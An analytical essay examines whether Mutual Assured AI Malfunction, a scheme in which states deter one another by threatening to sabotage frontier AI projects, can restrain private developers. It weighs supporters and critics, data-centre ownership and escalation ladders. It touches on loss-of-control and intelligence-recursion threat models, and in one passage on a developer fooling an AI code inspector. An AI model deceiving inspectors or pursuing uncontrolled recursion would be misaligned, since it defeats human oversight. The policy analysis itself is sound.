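# Can threats of sabotage between states govern frontier AI built by private companies?

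## What sabotage deterrence is, and who builds frontier AI

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states hold back one another's most dangerous artificial intelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) coined the name in *Superintelligence Strategy*, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument concerns states, above all the United States and China. But private companies build most of these projects, so a threat from one government to another affects what gets built only indirectly.

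### Denial, punishment and the threat to sabotage

Deterrence means keeping others from doing something they might want to do. The RAND study *What Deters and Why* (2018) distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by denial means persuading the other side that the action will fail, for example by putting enough troops on a border that an invader could not easily take the territory. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a separate penalty, such as economic sanctions, even if the action succeeds. Most real strategies mix the two. Some classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive, because a rival can count troops on a border but has to guess whether a state will carry out a threat of punishment.

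MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, but an unusual form of it, because a state would have to sabotage a rival's project. Military denial is close to plain defence, which a state can carry out on its own territory.

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a rival building one threatens every other state, whether or not it keeps control of the system. If the rival keeps control, it can speed up all its later military research and might develop weapons that undo the nuclear balance, such as sensors that find hidden submarines or an effective missile defence. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the rival's allies. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project before it finishes, and promises of peaceful use would not reassure them.

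On this account, the quickest way to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take one year. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose recursion as a red line, a threshold of development that would provoke sabotage.

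The political scientist James Fearon disputes the military premise in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give a state confidence in a disarming first strike, since a well-prepared opponent can hide, move and multiply its weapons. The disagreement may not matter much here, because, as Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection, leaders act on what they believe a rival's AI will do, and a mistaken belief can start a preventive attack as well as a correct one.

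### The ladder, and the difference from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage that degrades a project, and then to overt sabotage, chiefly cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centres or their power supply come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the strategy shifts from denial to punishment at this rung.

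Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states already live under the threat of sabotage, because large data centres are hard to bury or defend and AI projects are open to spying and interference. They want governments to make this situation safer by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, keeping data centres away from cities, leaving them unfortified and opening them to inspection. Today, companies make most of those decisions. A government that wanted inspectors inside a data centre would need the owner's cooperation.

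MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford explains that neither the United States nor China launches a nuclear attack on the other because the country attacked could very probably still strike back with devastating effect. Retaliation also has a clear trigger, the nuclear attack itself. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project before it is complete, on a judgement that it has become dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat therefore requires no capacity to hit back after an attack, and that it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, because the deterrent is fear of losing the project.

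They call this preemption, but Mueller would call most of it prevention. A preemptive attacker strikes because the other side is about to, while a preventive attacker strikes because waiting would leave it worse off. The difference matters legally because a preemptive war may be lawful but a merely preventive one usually is not, as he notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

A threat based on denial has a problem that nuclear deterrence does not. RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman objected that a state loses its AI project whether it halts the work or suffers sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat applies to especially risky methods such as recursion. A state that gives those up can keep the rest of its AI, while one that refuses has to spend heavily on protection and risks further escalation. This reply is convincing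 if outsiders can tell the risky work from the rest. MIRI doubts that they can, because AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a model trained to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research as well.

### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Chinese company Huawei makes chips and owns large stocks of them.

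Companies often train AI models on machines they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Google and Meta presumably run their laboratories mostly on their own chips.

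Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of that capacity goes to ordinary commercial work such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers combined probably used less than half.

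The largest data centres are American. The table lists the three largest operating in November 2026 and the five largest under construction or expansion. Power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and owners and users come from a separate Epoch AI list. A dash means a site is outside the top three operating or the top five planned.

| Site | Owner | Users | Power now | Power planned |
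|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | – |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | – | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | – | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | – | 1,632 MW (2028) |

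For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The figures are estimates, based mostly on satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The top two could easily be in the reverse order.

China's sites are much smaller, as far as outsiders can see. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has 170 megawatts of power and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The site has 18% of the power of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it has only 7% of the computing capacity. This suggests that Huawei's chips are well behind the American ones. Companies are central to the Chinese industry too. Epoch AI uses "China" to label chips sold to firms based there, and warns that the label does not imply government ownership.

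These arrangements complicate any threat. An attack on Colossus 2 would damage SpaceX's property and interrupt the work of Anthropic, a competitor that rents space there. In an attack on New Carlisle, Amazon would lose a building, while Anthropic could move some of its work to other suppliers. Not all of American developers' infrastructure is in the United States. G42, an Emirati company, owns the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates that will serve OpenAI, so a threat against that site would involve two governments before it reached OpenAI.

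The US government buys and regulates AI more than it builds it. The armed forces already use AI in their operations, and federal agencies can attach conditions to their AI purchases, as CNAS recommends. Companies decide much of the rest. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and the company itself decided to withhold the model from the public.

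Washington's export controls affect Chinese AI developers more than American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could manufacture at home until 2028 or 2029. Beijing plans computing capacity more directly. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state programme, "East Data, West Computing", that set a national capacity target for 2025. China also had 14 national supercomputing centres by 2023.

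Most of the money for the American AI build-out is private. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, 84% more than the year before, and Quartz (2026) cites projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the AI figure includes much computing unrelated to superintelligence, but it shows that companies now spend on a scale once associated with wartime governments.

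AI companies also decide what the money is for, which makes the nuclear case a poor precedent. A foreign power that wanted to stop the American bomb in 1943 would have had to threaten the United States government, which had ordered the work, paid for it and could have shut it down. In that case, as in Iran's enrichment programme, the party under threat was also the builder. CNAS recounts that American companies entered nuclear power only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, about a decade after the weapons programme. In AI, companies have led while the dangers are still coming to light. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write of several "AI Manhattan Projects" financed by powerful corporations, but their deterrence theory still relies on states threatening other states.

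### Two routes from a threat to a company

A threat of sabotage could restrain a company by an indirect route or a direct one. On the indirect route, the threat leads the host state, the state with legal authority over the company, to restrain it. On the direct route, the company's managers, or the investors and cloud providers they depend on, conclude without a government order that a project is not worth pursuing if a foreign power is likely to wreck it.

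Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the economist Thomas Schelling's general conditions for an effective threat: it must be clear, credible and large enough to alter the target's calculation, and it must come with reassurance that compliance will avert the harm. MIRI's checklist adds that the deterrer must be able to monitor the red line. When a company is involved, meeting these requirements takes a series of steps. Somebody has to notice the threat, believe it, pass it on and obey it, and the rival has to be able to see that it has been obeyed.

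Governments can receive threats through embassies and intelligence services, but a company may learn of one from the news, or from its own government if officials choose to share it. Threats are especially hard to convey on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, because covert sabotage that works as intended can look like an ordinary technical failure, and a company that blames its own engineers won't know it has been warned.

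The credibility of a sabotage threat depends on whether the rival looks able and willing to carry it out. The theorists who preferred denial were thinking of visible forces, but a state that reveals a covert means of sabotage helps its target fix the weakness it exploits. MIRI also questions how much sabotage can achieve. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the essay's tabletop exercises, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them. A handful of war games is weak evidence, but a company that expects a delay of some months will weigh the threat very differently from one that expects to lose everything.

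The next link, from the host state to the company, exists only on the indirect route. A host state that receives a credible threat does not have to restrict the company. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says it might instead protect the data centres, promise retaliation, or try to reassure the rival. Any of these could leave the company free to continue. MIRI suggests that private development makes inaction even more tempting, because officials may fear that intervening would spoil their country's chance of winning the race. The direct route avoids this obstacle, but a company has no army or diplomatic service, so a frightened one would naturally ask its government for protection, which puts the decision back with the host state.

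It is harder to make an industry comply than a single programme. If four leading developers stop short of a recursion and a fifth goes ahead, the rival state still faces the danger it wanted to prevent. On the indirect route, the host state needs legal powers over every developer and must use them in time. On the direct route, each company must decide separately to stop, while unsure whether its competitors have done the same.

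The rival also has to see that the companies have complied. Otherwise it may attack anyway, and a company that expects an attack either way has no reason to hold back. Satellite images can show a building, its cooling equipment and roughly how much power it can draw, but not what the chips are doing. Epoch AI cautions that one data centre may run many jobs at once or serve several customers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat that was supposed to secure them. Ordinary espionage can supply some of the missing knowledge at the start, which may break this circle. But it doesn't assure the company that it will be safe, because the company cannot know what foreign spies have seen or how they have interpreted it.

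A break at any link defeats the threat on that route. If each of the five links on the indirect route had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they surely depend on one another, because a government that takes a threat seriously is also more likely to act on it.

Applying sabotage deterrence to private companies raises three questions. Can the US and Chinese governments restrain their companies? Do rivals hold a state responsible for what its companies build, and is it responsible under international law? How does a company respond when a foreign government threatens its most valuable project, given that it has investors to repay and competitors close behind?

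## The case that threats of sabotage can restrain corporate AI

Supporters of MAIM think it matters little who owns an AI project, because a rival state can disrupt a company's project about as easily as a government's and would have the same reasons to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues made the original case in March 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja defended it that September.

### Weaknesses that private ownership does not remove

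Training the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres that are hard to bury or defend. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A government project would need the same chips and similar buildings, so private ownership doesn't change these vulnerabilities.

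Companies are easy to spy on as well. In a podcast interview, Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book in terms of AI" and said he thought China could read the leading companies' internal messages without much trouble (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). He said Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the top researchers at these companies and Beijing could put pressure on them through their families, though he was not accusing them of spying. Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, considers it safe to assume that China has been monitoring OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers).

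A company could try to close these gaps. Hendrycks expects that protection against a superpower would take many years and undermine American competitiveness. Companies might have to dismiss their Chinese researchers and get security clearances for everyone else, and he thinks they would lose much of their workforce as a result. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore give priority to keeping out terrorists and disloyal insiders, which is a much lower standard. The argument about expense and delay is probably stronger for a company than for a state. A government can pay for fortifications out of taxes, whereas a company that spends two years on them may lose its customers to a competitor that didn't build any.

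The weakness may not last, however. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper that favours deterrence over an AI race, raises the possibility that security at large, well-funded projects will improve. If such projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals would have only ballistic attacks left to threaten, a situation the paper treats as dangerously unstable.

For now, Hendrycks and colleagues conclude, a state that bids for AI dominance should expect to lose its project if even one capable rival finds the bid unacceptable. Additional rivals strengthen the threat. If three states each had an independent 50% chance of disabling a project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Nobody knows the true odds, and real states would watch what the others did, but the example shows why the developer is at a disadvantage. It has to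 satisfy every capable rival, because any of them could attempt sabotage without anyone else's agreement.

Supporters see no need for a treaty at the outset because each state can spy and threaten on its own. The target doesn't have to be a formal state project either. The "AI Manhattan Projects" in the original paper include corporate ones, and its reasons for expecting sabotage of an official American project apply equally to a large company, since a rival could easily find the data centres and many of the researchers have family in rival countries. Supporters base these points on known features of the industry, but they have less evidence that sabotage would do lasting damage, as MIRI's doubts about Stuxnet suggest.

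### Why a company's plans would alarm a rival

Rival governments can learn what AI companies intend from their leaders' public statements. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that most frontier companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. A rival state cannot safely assume that those companies are wrong about what the recursion would achieve.

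Some employees have since described the same goal with alarm. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 170 million views within a week. A foreign intelligence service can learn the companies' goal from statements like these, but not how close any company is to reaching it, which a rival would need to know before choosing when to act.

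Wildeford and other critics doubt that governments have the foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. They add that many American security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts are less alert. Hendrycks was more cautious in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, where he said he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China was already discussing this kind of deterrence. So the claim that rivals will act is a forecast about how governments will think once AI becomes more prominent.

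Supporters also have to explain why sabotaging another country's industry would be legitimate. The RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence. They argue that disabling a project that threatens a rival's existence would be self-defence, so others can consider a bid for dominance an act of war. They mean this as a strategic judgement, not a claim that building superintelligence breaks international law. They accept that few people yet see building it as a grave escalation. But mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, and they expect norms to change for superintelligence as they did for nuclear weapons.

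The self-defence argument fits a state that wants dominance better than it fits a company that wants profit. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that a rival state cannot rely on anyone's peaceful intentions, since the company's government might take over the finished system. Their concern about losing control of AI applies more directly to companies, because an uncontrolled system would endanger other countries whatever the company intended.

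### Deterrence without a known attacker or an exact red line

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney objected that the victim of AI sabotage would often be unsure who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja think the two are judging MAIM as a threat of retaliation, when it relies on the fear of losing the project.

This reasoning should apply to a company as well as to a state. An investor deciding whether to finance a project cares more about the chance of losing it to sabotage than about who the saboteur is. But the company has to know what the attacker objected to, or it cannot tell which research to give up.

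Red lines are supposed to supply that information. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a recursion. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the path from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If the line still proved too close to the danger, they say, inspections could help states enforce earlier ones.

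Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain what people do. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack anyone who builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be useless because people understand the term so differently. They expect governments to start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. If talks fail, a mild act of sabotage can serve as a warning.

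The cyberattack comparison is only partly convincing. A state that disables a power grid has plainly done something hostile, and its leaders presumably gave the order. A company may automate its research one task at a time, without making any single decision that its managers would recognise as crossing a line. When a legal standard is vague, companies can consult lawyers and past court decisions, but they would have no such guidance on what a foreign government would tolerate.

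### How threats could lead to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a path to cooperation. If two rivals agree to stop a dangerous kind of AI research, neither will trust the agreement unless they can detect cheating and respond to it, and neither will hurry to build an inspection system without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage is meant to provide that reason, because a state can protect its less dangerous AI projects by opening them to inspection and showing that they are harmless. On this account, states begin with spying and the ability to sabotage, then discuss what each would tolerate, and later supplement spying with formal verification.

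Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and technology that would confirm where chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might examine a developer's code and report only whether the code complied. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. It would especially help companies, which have trade secrets to protect from foreign inspectors. But the developer would control the code under inspection and might know the inspecting AI well enough to fool it.

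In the interview, Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. It allowed countries to fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory to check on military activities. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state fortifies its AI development while refusing transparency and talks, its rivals will have ample evidence of hostile intentions. This evidence is harder to interpret when companies develop the AI, because a company may strengthen its security to keep out criminals and competitors, and a rival state could mistake that for hostile preparation by the host government.

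### How fear could make states police themselves

Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come closest to explaining how a foreign threat could restrain AI development at home. They describe four possible futures. In the one they call "Threat of Sabotage", fear of interference causes countries to "self-police and avoid provocative AI development". The other three are an international halt to frontier AI development, an American national project to win the race, and a future close to the present in which companies develop AI with little government intervention.

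When one state decides that a rival's AI might give the rival a decisive advantage or escape the rival's control, it threatens sabotage or begins with a mild form of it. The rival concludes that its most provocative projects would probably fail or cause a wider conflict, so it keeps AI development within its borders below the dangerous level. Each state can threaten the other, so both slow down even without an agreement. Barnett and Scher say this could develop from a world in which private companies build AI, once America's rivals become worried enough.

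Whether such a regime would be stable depends on what states can see, what they can sabotage, and what Barnett and Scher call breakout time. This is the time a country needs to advance secretly from the permitted level of AI to a decisive advantage. A rival has to notice the project and disable it before that time runs out:

*time to detect + time to sabotage < breakout time*

If the rival wants the host state to restrain its company, it also has to allow time for that. Suppose the rival needs three months to notice a project and one month to disable it, and the breakout time is six months. It can disable the project with two months to spare. If it first warns the host state and gives officials four months to stop the company, the total rises to eight months and the threat no longer works. The rival would then have a reason to attack without warning, leaving the company no chance to comply.

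Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories. Barnett and Scher compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which governments destroyed some of their own warships. Most big data centres, however, belong to companies. Countries might also have to delete AI systems that can automate AI research, since these could make breakout times very short even on limited computing power. Barnett and Scher think such deletion would be difficult to verify. Outsiders could also miss a dangerous advance if it came from modest additional training of an existing model.

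Security at AI companies would have to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to watch the project and sabotage it. Nobody has explained why a company would keep its defences within that range. Each act of sabotage also shows the victim a weakness to repair, and Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that rivals would eventually run out of ways to sabotage a project.

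Barnett and Scher's historical examples of sabotage are the Allied operations against Germany's nuclear weapons work in the Second World War and the later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. All the targets were government programmes. Barnett and Scher leave open whether states have a record of sabotaging private companies. The 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres are relevant to that question.

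They describe this regime but don't recommend it, calling it reckless and dangerous. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium. Even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other's military use of AI, they add, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons, which companies already have.

### The assumed step from government to company

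The whole case, including Barnett and Scher's self-policing, assumes that a government that decides to hold back can make its companies do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja give reasons why a rival would threaten sabotage and why a state would take the threat seriously, but they don't explain which officials would then order a company to stop, under what law, or how quickly.

When Frazier asked whether the theory gave AI companies any responsibility for slowing down, Hendrycks replied that he did not think they would "voluntarily halt". He said that competition and the need to raise money largely predetermined their behaviour, and that public pressure might at best increase their safety spending by about 1% of their budgets. He wanted people to press their governments instead. In his view, deterrence between states would move competition away from superintelligence and into fields such as robotics,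 AI chips and drones.

This argument relies almost entirely on the indirect route. Hendrycks's description of companies could also support the direct route, because if they go where the money is, a credible risk of losing a multibillion-dollar project ought to influence them. But he did not make that argument in the interview. A more recent essay by Amodei fits Hendrycks's view that companies cannot easily slow down alone. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei used the essay, published in September 2026, to ask AI laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier and to include more outside observers.

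A government cannot restrain a company without knowing what the company is doing. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks imagined White House officials learning of a big new Chinese AI project and asking how far American companies have got. In his scenario nobody knows, because the government no longer requires reports. He said China probably has more insight into those companies than Washington does. If he is right, a government that received a warning might be unable to judge whether it was justified. He proposed that companies report their models' capabilities, and suggested that the government could require this under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. With these reports, officials would know when to step in, but they would still need the power and the will to do so.

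To keep advanced AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend detailed records of chip ownership, physical inspections of data centres and round-the-clock monitoring with tamper-evident cameras. These tools would also help a government supervise its own developers, although inspectors who count chips cannot tell whether a company is using them for an intelligence recursion, in which AI autonomously develops better AI.

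The host state's willingness to restrain its companies is less certain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes a proposal for an American strategy to deter attacks on the country's AI systems by threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Under that policy, Washington's first response to a threat against an American company would be to defend it. Restraint is also politically difficult because any move to slow American companies risks giving China an advantage, as Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes. The wider strategy that includes MAIM also calls for the government to strengthen the industry. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents that strategy to general readers, proposes both deterrence and renewed investment in American chip manufacturing.

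Supporters have a reasonable answer to the worry about China. The threat is mutual, so Chinese companies would face it too, and *Against racing to AGI* counts the resulting slowdown on both sides among the main attractions of deterrence. A government would give up little by restraining its companies if its rival did the same at about the same time. But each government would have to believe that the other wanted to restrain its companies and could do so.

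The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with only financial and physical limits on either. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect deterrence between the superpowers to slow the companies too. But more than a year after the theory was published, Ferguson saw no meaningful regulation of either race. Supporters could fairly reply that their red line is fully autonomous AI research, which no company has announced, so nobody has yet had to carry out the threat or give way to it.

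## The case that private ownership breaks the deterrent

Many objections to MAIM would apply equally to a race between two government laboratories. Others are stronger when companies build the AI, because the government that receives a threat doesn't run the project that provoked it.

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on the theory, points out that MAIM requires each state to limit AI development at home while threatening its rival into doing the same. His seven conditions for success cover the clarity, credibility and force of the threat and the rival's ability to monitor the red line. They also require that nobody can reach the dangerous result without crossing that line, and that the threatened side weighs what it stands to gain and lose.

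Abecassis assumes that the American and Chinese governments both make and receive the threats. A government meets his last condition if its leaders think about consequences. But when companies build the AI, those leaders don't decide what to train. The American government could understand a threat and want to comply, but still fail to stop a laboratory.

Delaney, Wildeford's co-author, has since examined the theory alone in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He treats the United States as a single decision-maker, which he admits is a simplification because private companies make many of the key decisions. He defends it by arguing that Washington would probably take a more active role once China began sabotaging American projects.

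Delaney's account is plausible, since governments often take charge of an industry in an emergency. But a deterrent is supposed to work without anyone carrying it out, and on this account the government takes control of its companies only after the first attacks. Supporters of MAIM could accept this, since they would use mild sabotage as a warning, but officials might not notice covert sabotage at all.

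Delaney also puts numbers on the theory. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

*0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25*

None of the three steps covers whether American companies would obey a government that had backed down. If the chance that they would obey were also 70%, the combined probability would fall to about 18%. Sabotage could still delay a project even if no one obeyed, but a rival would then have to keep attacking.

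### Keeping private data centres open to attack

MAIM asks states to leave their AI projects vulnerable so that rivals can trust the threat of sabotage to restrain them. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, treats this as a form of reassurance, because a state that could not protect a bid for dominance seems less likely to attempt one. He doubts that the United States could offer this reassurance. Keeping the American industry vulnerable enough would be physically difficult because it is large and has many spare parts, and politically difficult because it belongs mainly to several private firms.

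A government with one national laboratory could decide not to fortify it. To get the same result from private industry, Washington would have to ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft to leave buildings worth tens of billions of dollars unprotected for the benefit of a foreign government. Their shareholders seem unlikely to agree, and members of Congress seem unlikely to defend the request.

Mueller sees a similar obstacle to the opposite policy, in which Washington tries to make its AI industry able to withstand attack. Companies could resist the loss of efficiency, and the government has only limited influence over them. So the American government might be unable to make data centres either dependably safe or dependably vulnerable. Their security would depend on what each owner thought worth paying for, and a rival could not treat it as a signal of American intentions.

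Mueller has since favored protection. To discourage attacks on the AI industry, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the industry more resilient. A company that followed this advice would weaken the mutual vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

Mazarr, another RAND analyst, doubts that either country's industry is vulnerable enough for the deterrent to work. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats.

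Supporters can answer that a rival needs to disable only the dangerous project, not the whole industry. Delaney notes that computing power is currently very centralised, and there are indeed few very large American sites. But leading developers rent from several suppliers and could move some of their work elsewhere. Abecassis adds that an attacker would face different kinds of hardware run by different organisations. He expects the owners to notice and limit the damage before it spreads to most of the machines, so the attack would only slow the work.

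Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise the cost of fortification, which should discourage companies from protecting themselves too well. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the theory added that a rival could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre.

This reply works better for deliberate fortification than for ordinary business decisions. A company might add a second cloud supplier because the first has run out of chips, or keep copies of its models in several places in case of fire. These measures make commercial sense, but they also make sabotage less effective. A rival government would look unreasonable if it called a backup copy a hostile act.

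### Why stop if stopping costs as much as sabotage?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state might as well press on, since halting would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack".

A little algebra shows how much depends on the word "essentially". Let *V* be the value to a state of finishing its project, and *H* the value of what it keeps if it halts. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and *C* the additional loss from sabotage compared with halting. The state does better by pressing on if

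*(1 − p)V + p(H − C) > H*

which simplifies to

*V − H > pC / (1 − p)*

If sabotage would leave the state no worse off than halting, *C* is zero. The state should then press on whenever it values finishing more than halting, even if the chance of sabotage is 90%, unless sabotage is certain to succeed. But if *C* is even moderately large, a high chance of sabotage strongly deters the state. At 90%, it should halt once *C* exceeds a ninth of the difference between *V* and *H*.

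Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can keep its less risky AI and would face severe consequences for refusing, which amounts to raising both *H* and *C*. They also set a lower standard of success. Even if a rival is determined to build superintelligence, they argue, escalating warnings would slow it down and confirm its intentions, so other states could respond with more confidence.

For a host state, private ownership may strengthen this answer. A government that stopped one company's intelligence recursion would keep the tax revenue and useful services of the rest of the industry. Because companies share data centres, an attack might also interrupt those services, which gives the government another reason to avoid one. *H* would be much smaller for the company that had staked its future on the recursion. The threat could therefore persuade the government to stop the recursion while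 the company looks for ways around the government's orders.

Mazarr also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so a threat of sabotage gives it a reason to hurry. Companies are already hurrying, and one that expected a foreign attack might decide that finishing first was safest, especially if it doubted that its competitors would stop.

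If a recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a rival has time to stop a single known project that is racing to finish. That time is less reassuring if the rival must watch several companies and cannot tell which is closest.

### A promise that has to cover every company

A target gives in to a threat only if it expects to be safer afterwards. It has to believe that the threat won't be carried out if it complies, a promise the political scientist Reid Pauly calls coercive assurance. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) argues that even a severe and believable threat can fail if the target doubts this promise, and that what makes a threat believable tends to make the promise less believable. A state that has secretly gained access to its rival's AI companies can certainly sabotage them, but because of that access, the rival may fear sabotage even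 if it complies.

Such fears have some historical basis. Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later American and British air power helped overthrow him.

Usually, the problem is whether the state making the threat is honest and self-controlled enough to keep its promise to hold back from sabotage. With private companies, even an honest state may be unable to make that promise. If one American company carries on with a recursion after Washington has persuaded the others to stop, Beijing cannot sincerely promise to hold back. Washington would have angered most of its industry without making the country safer.

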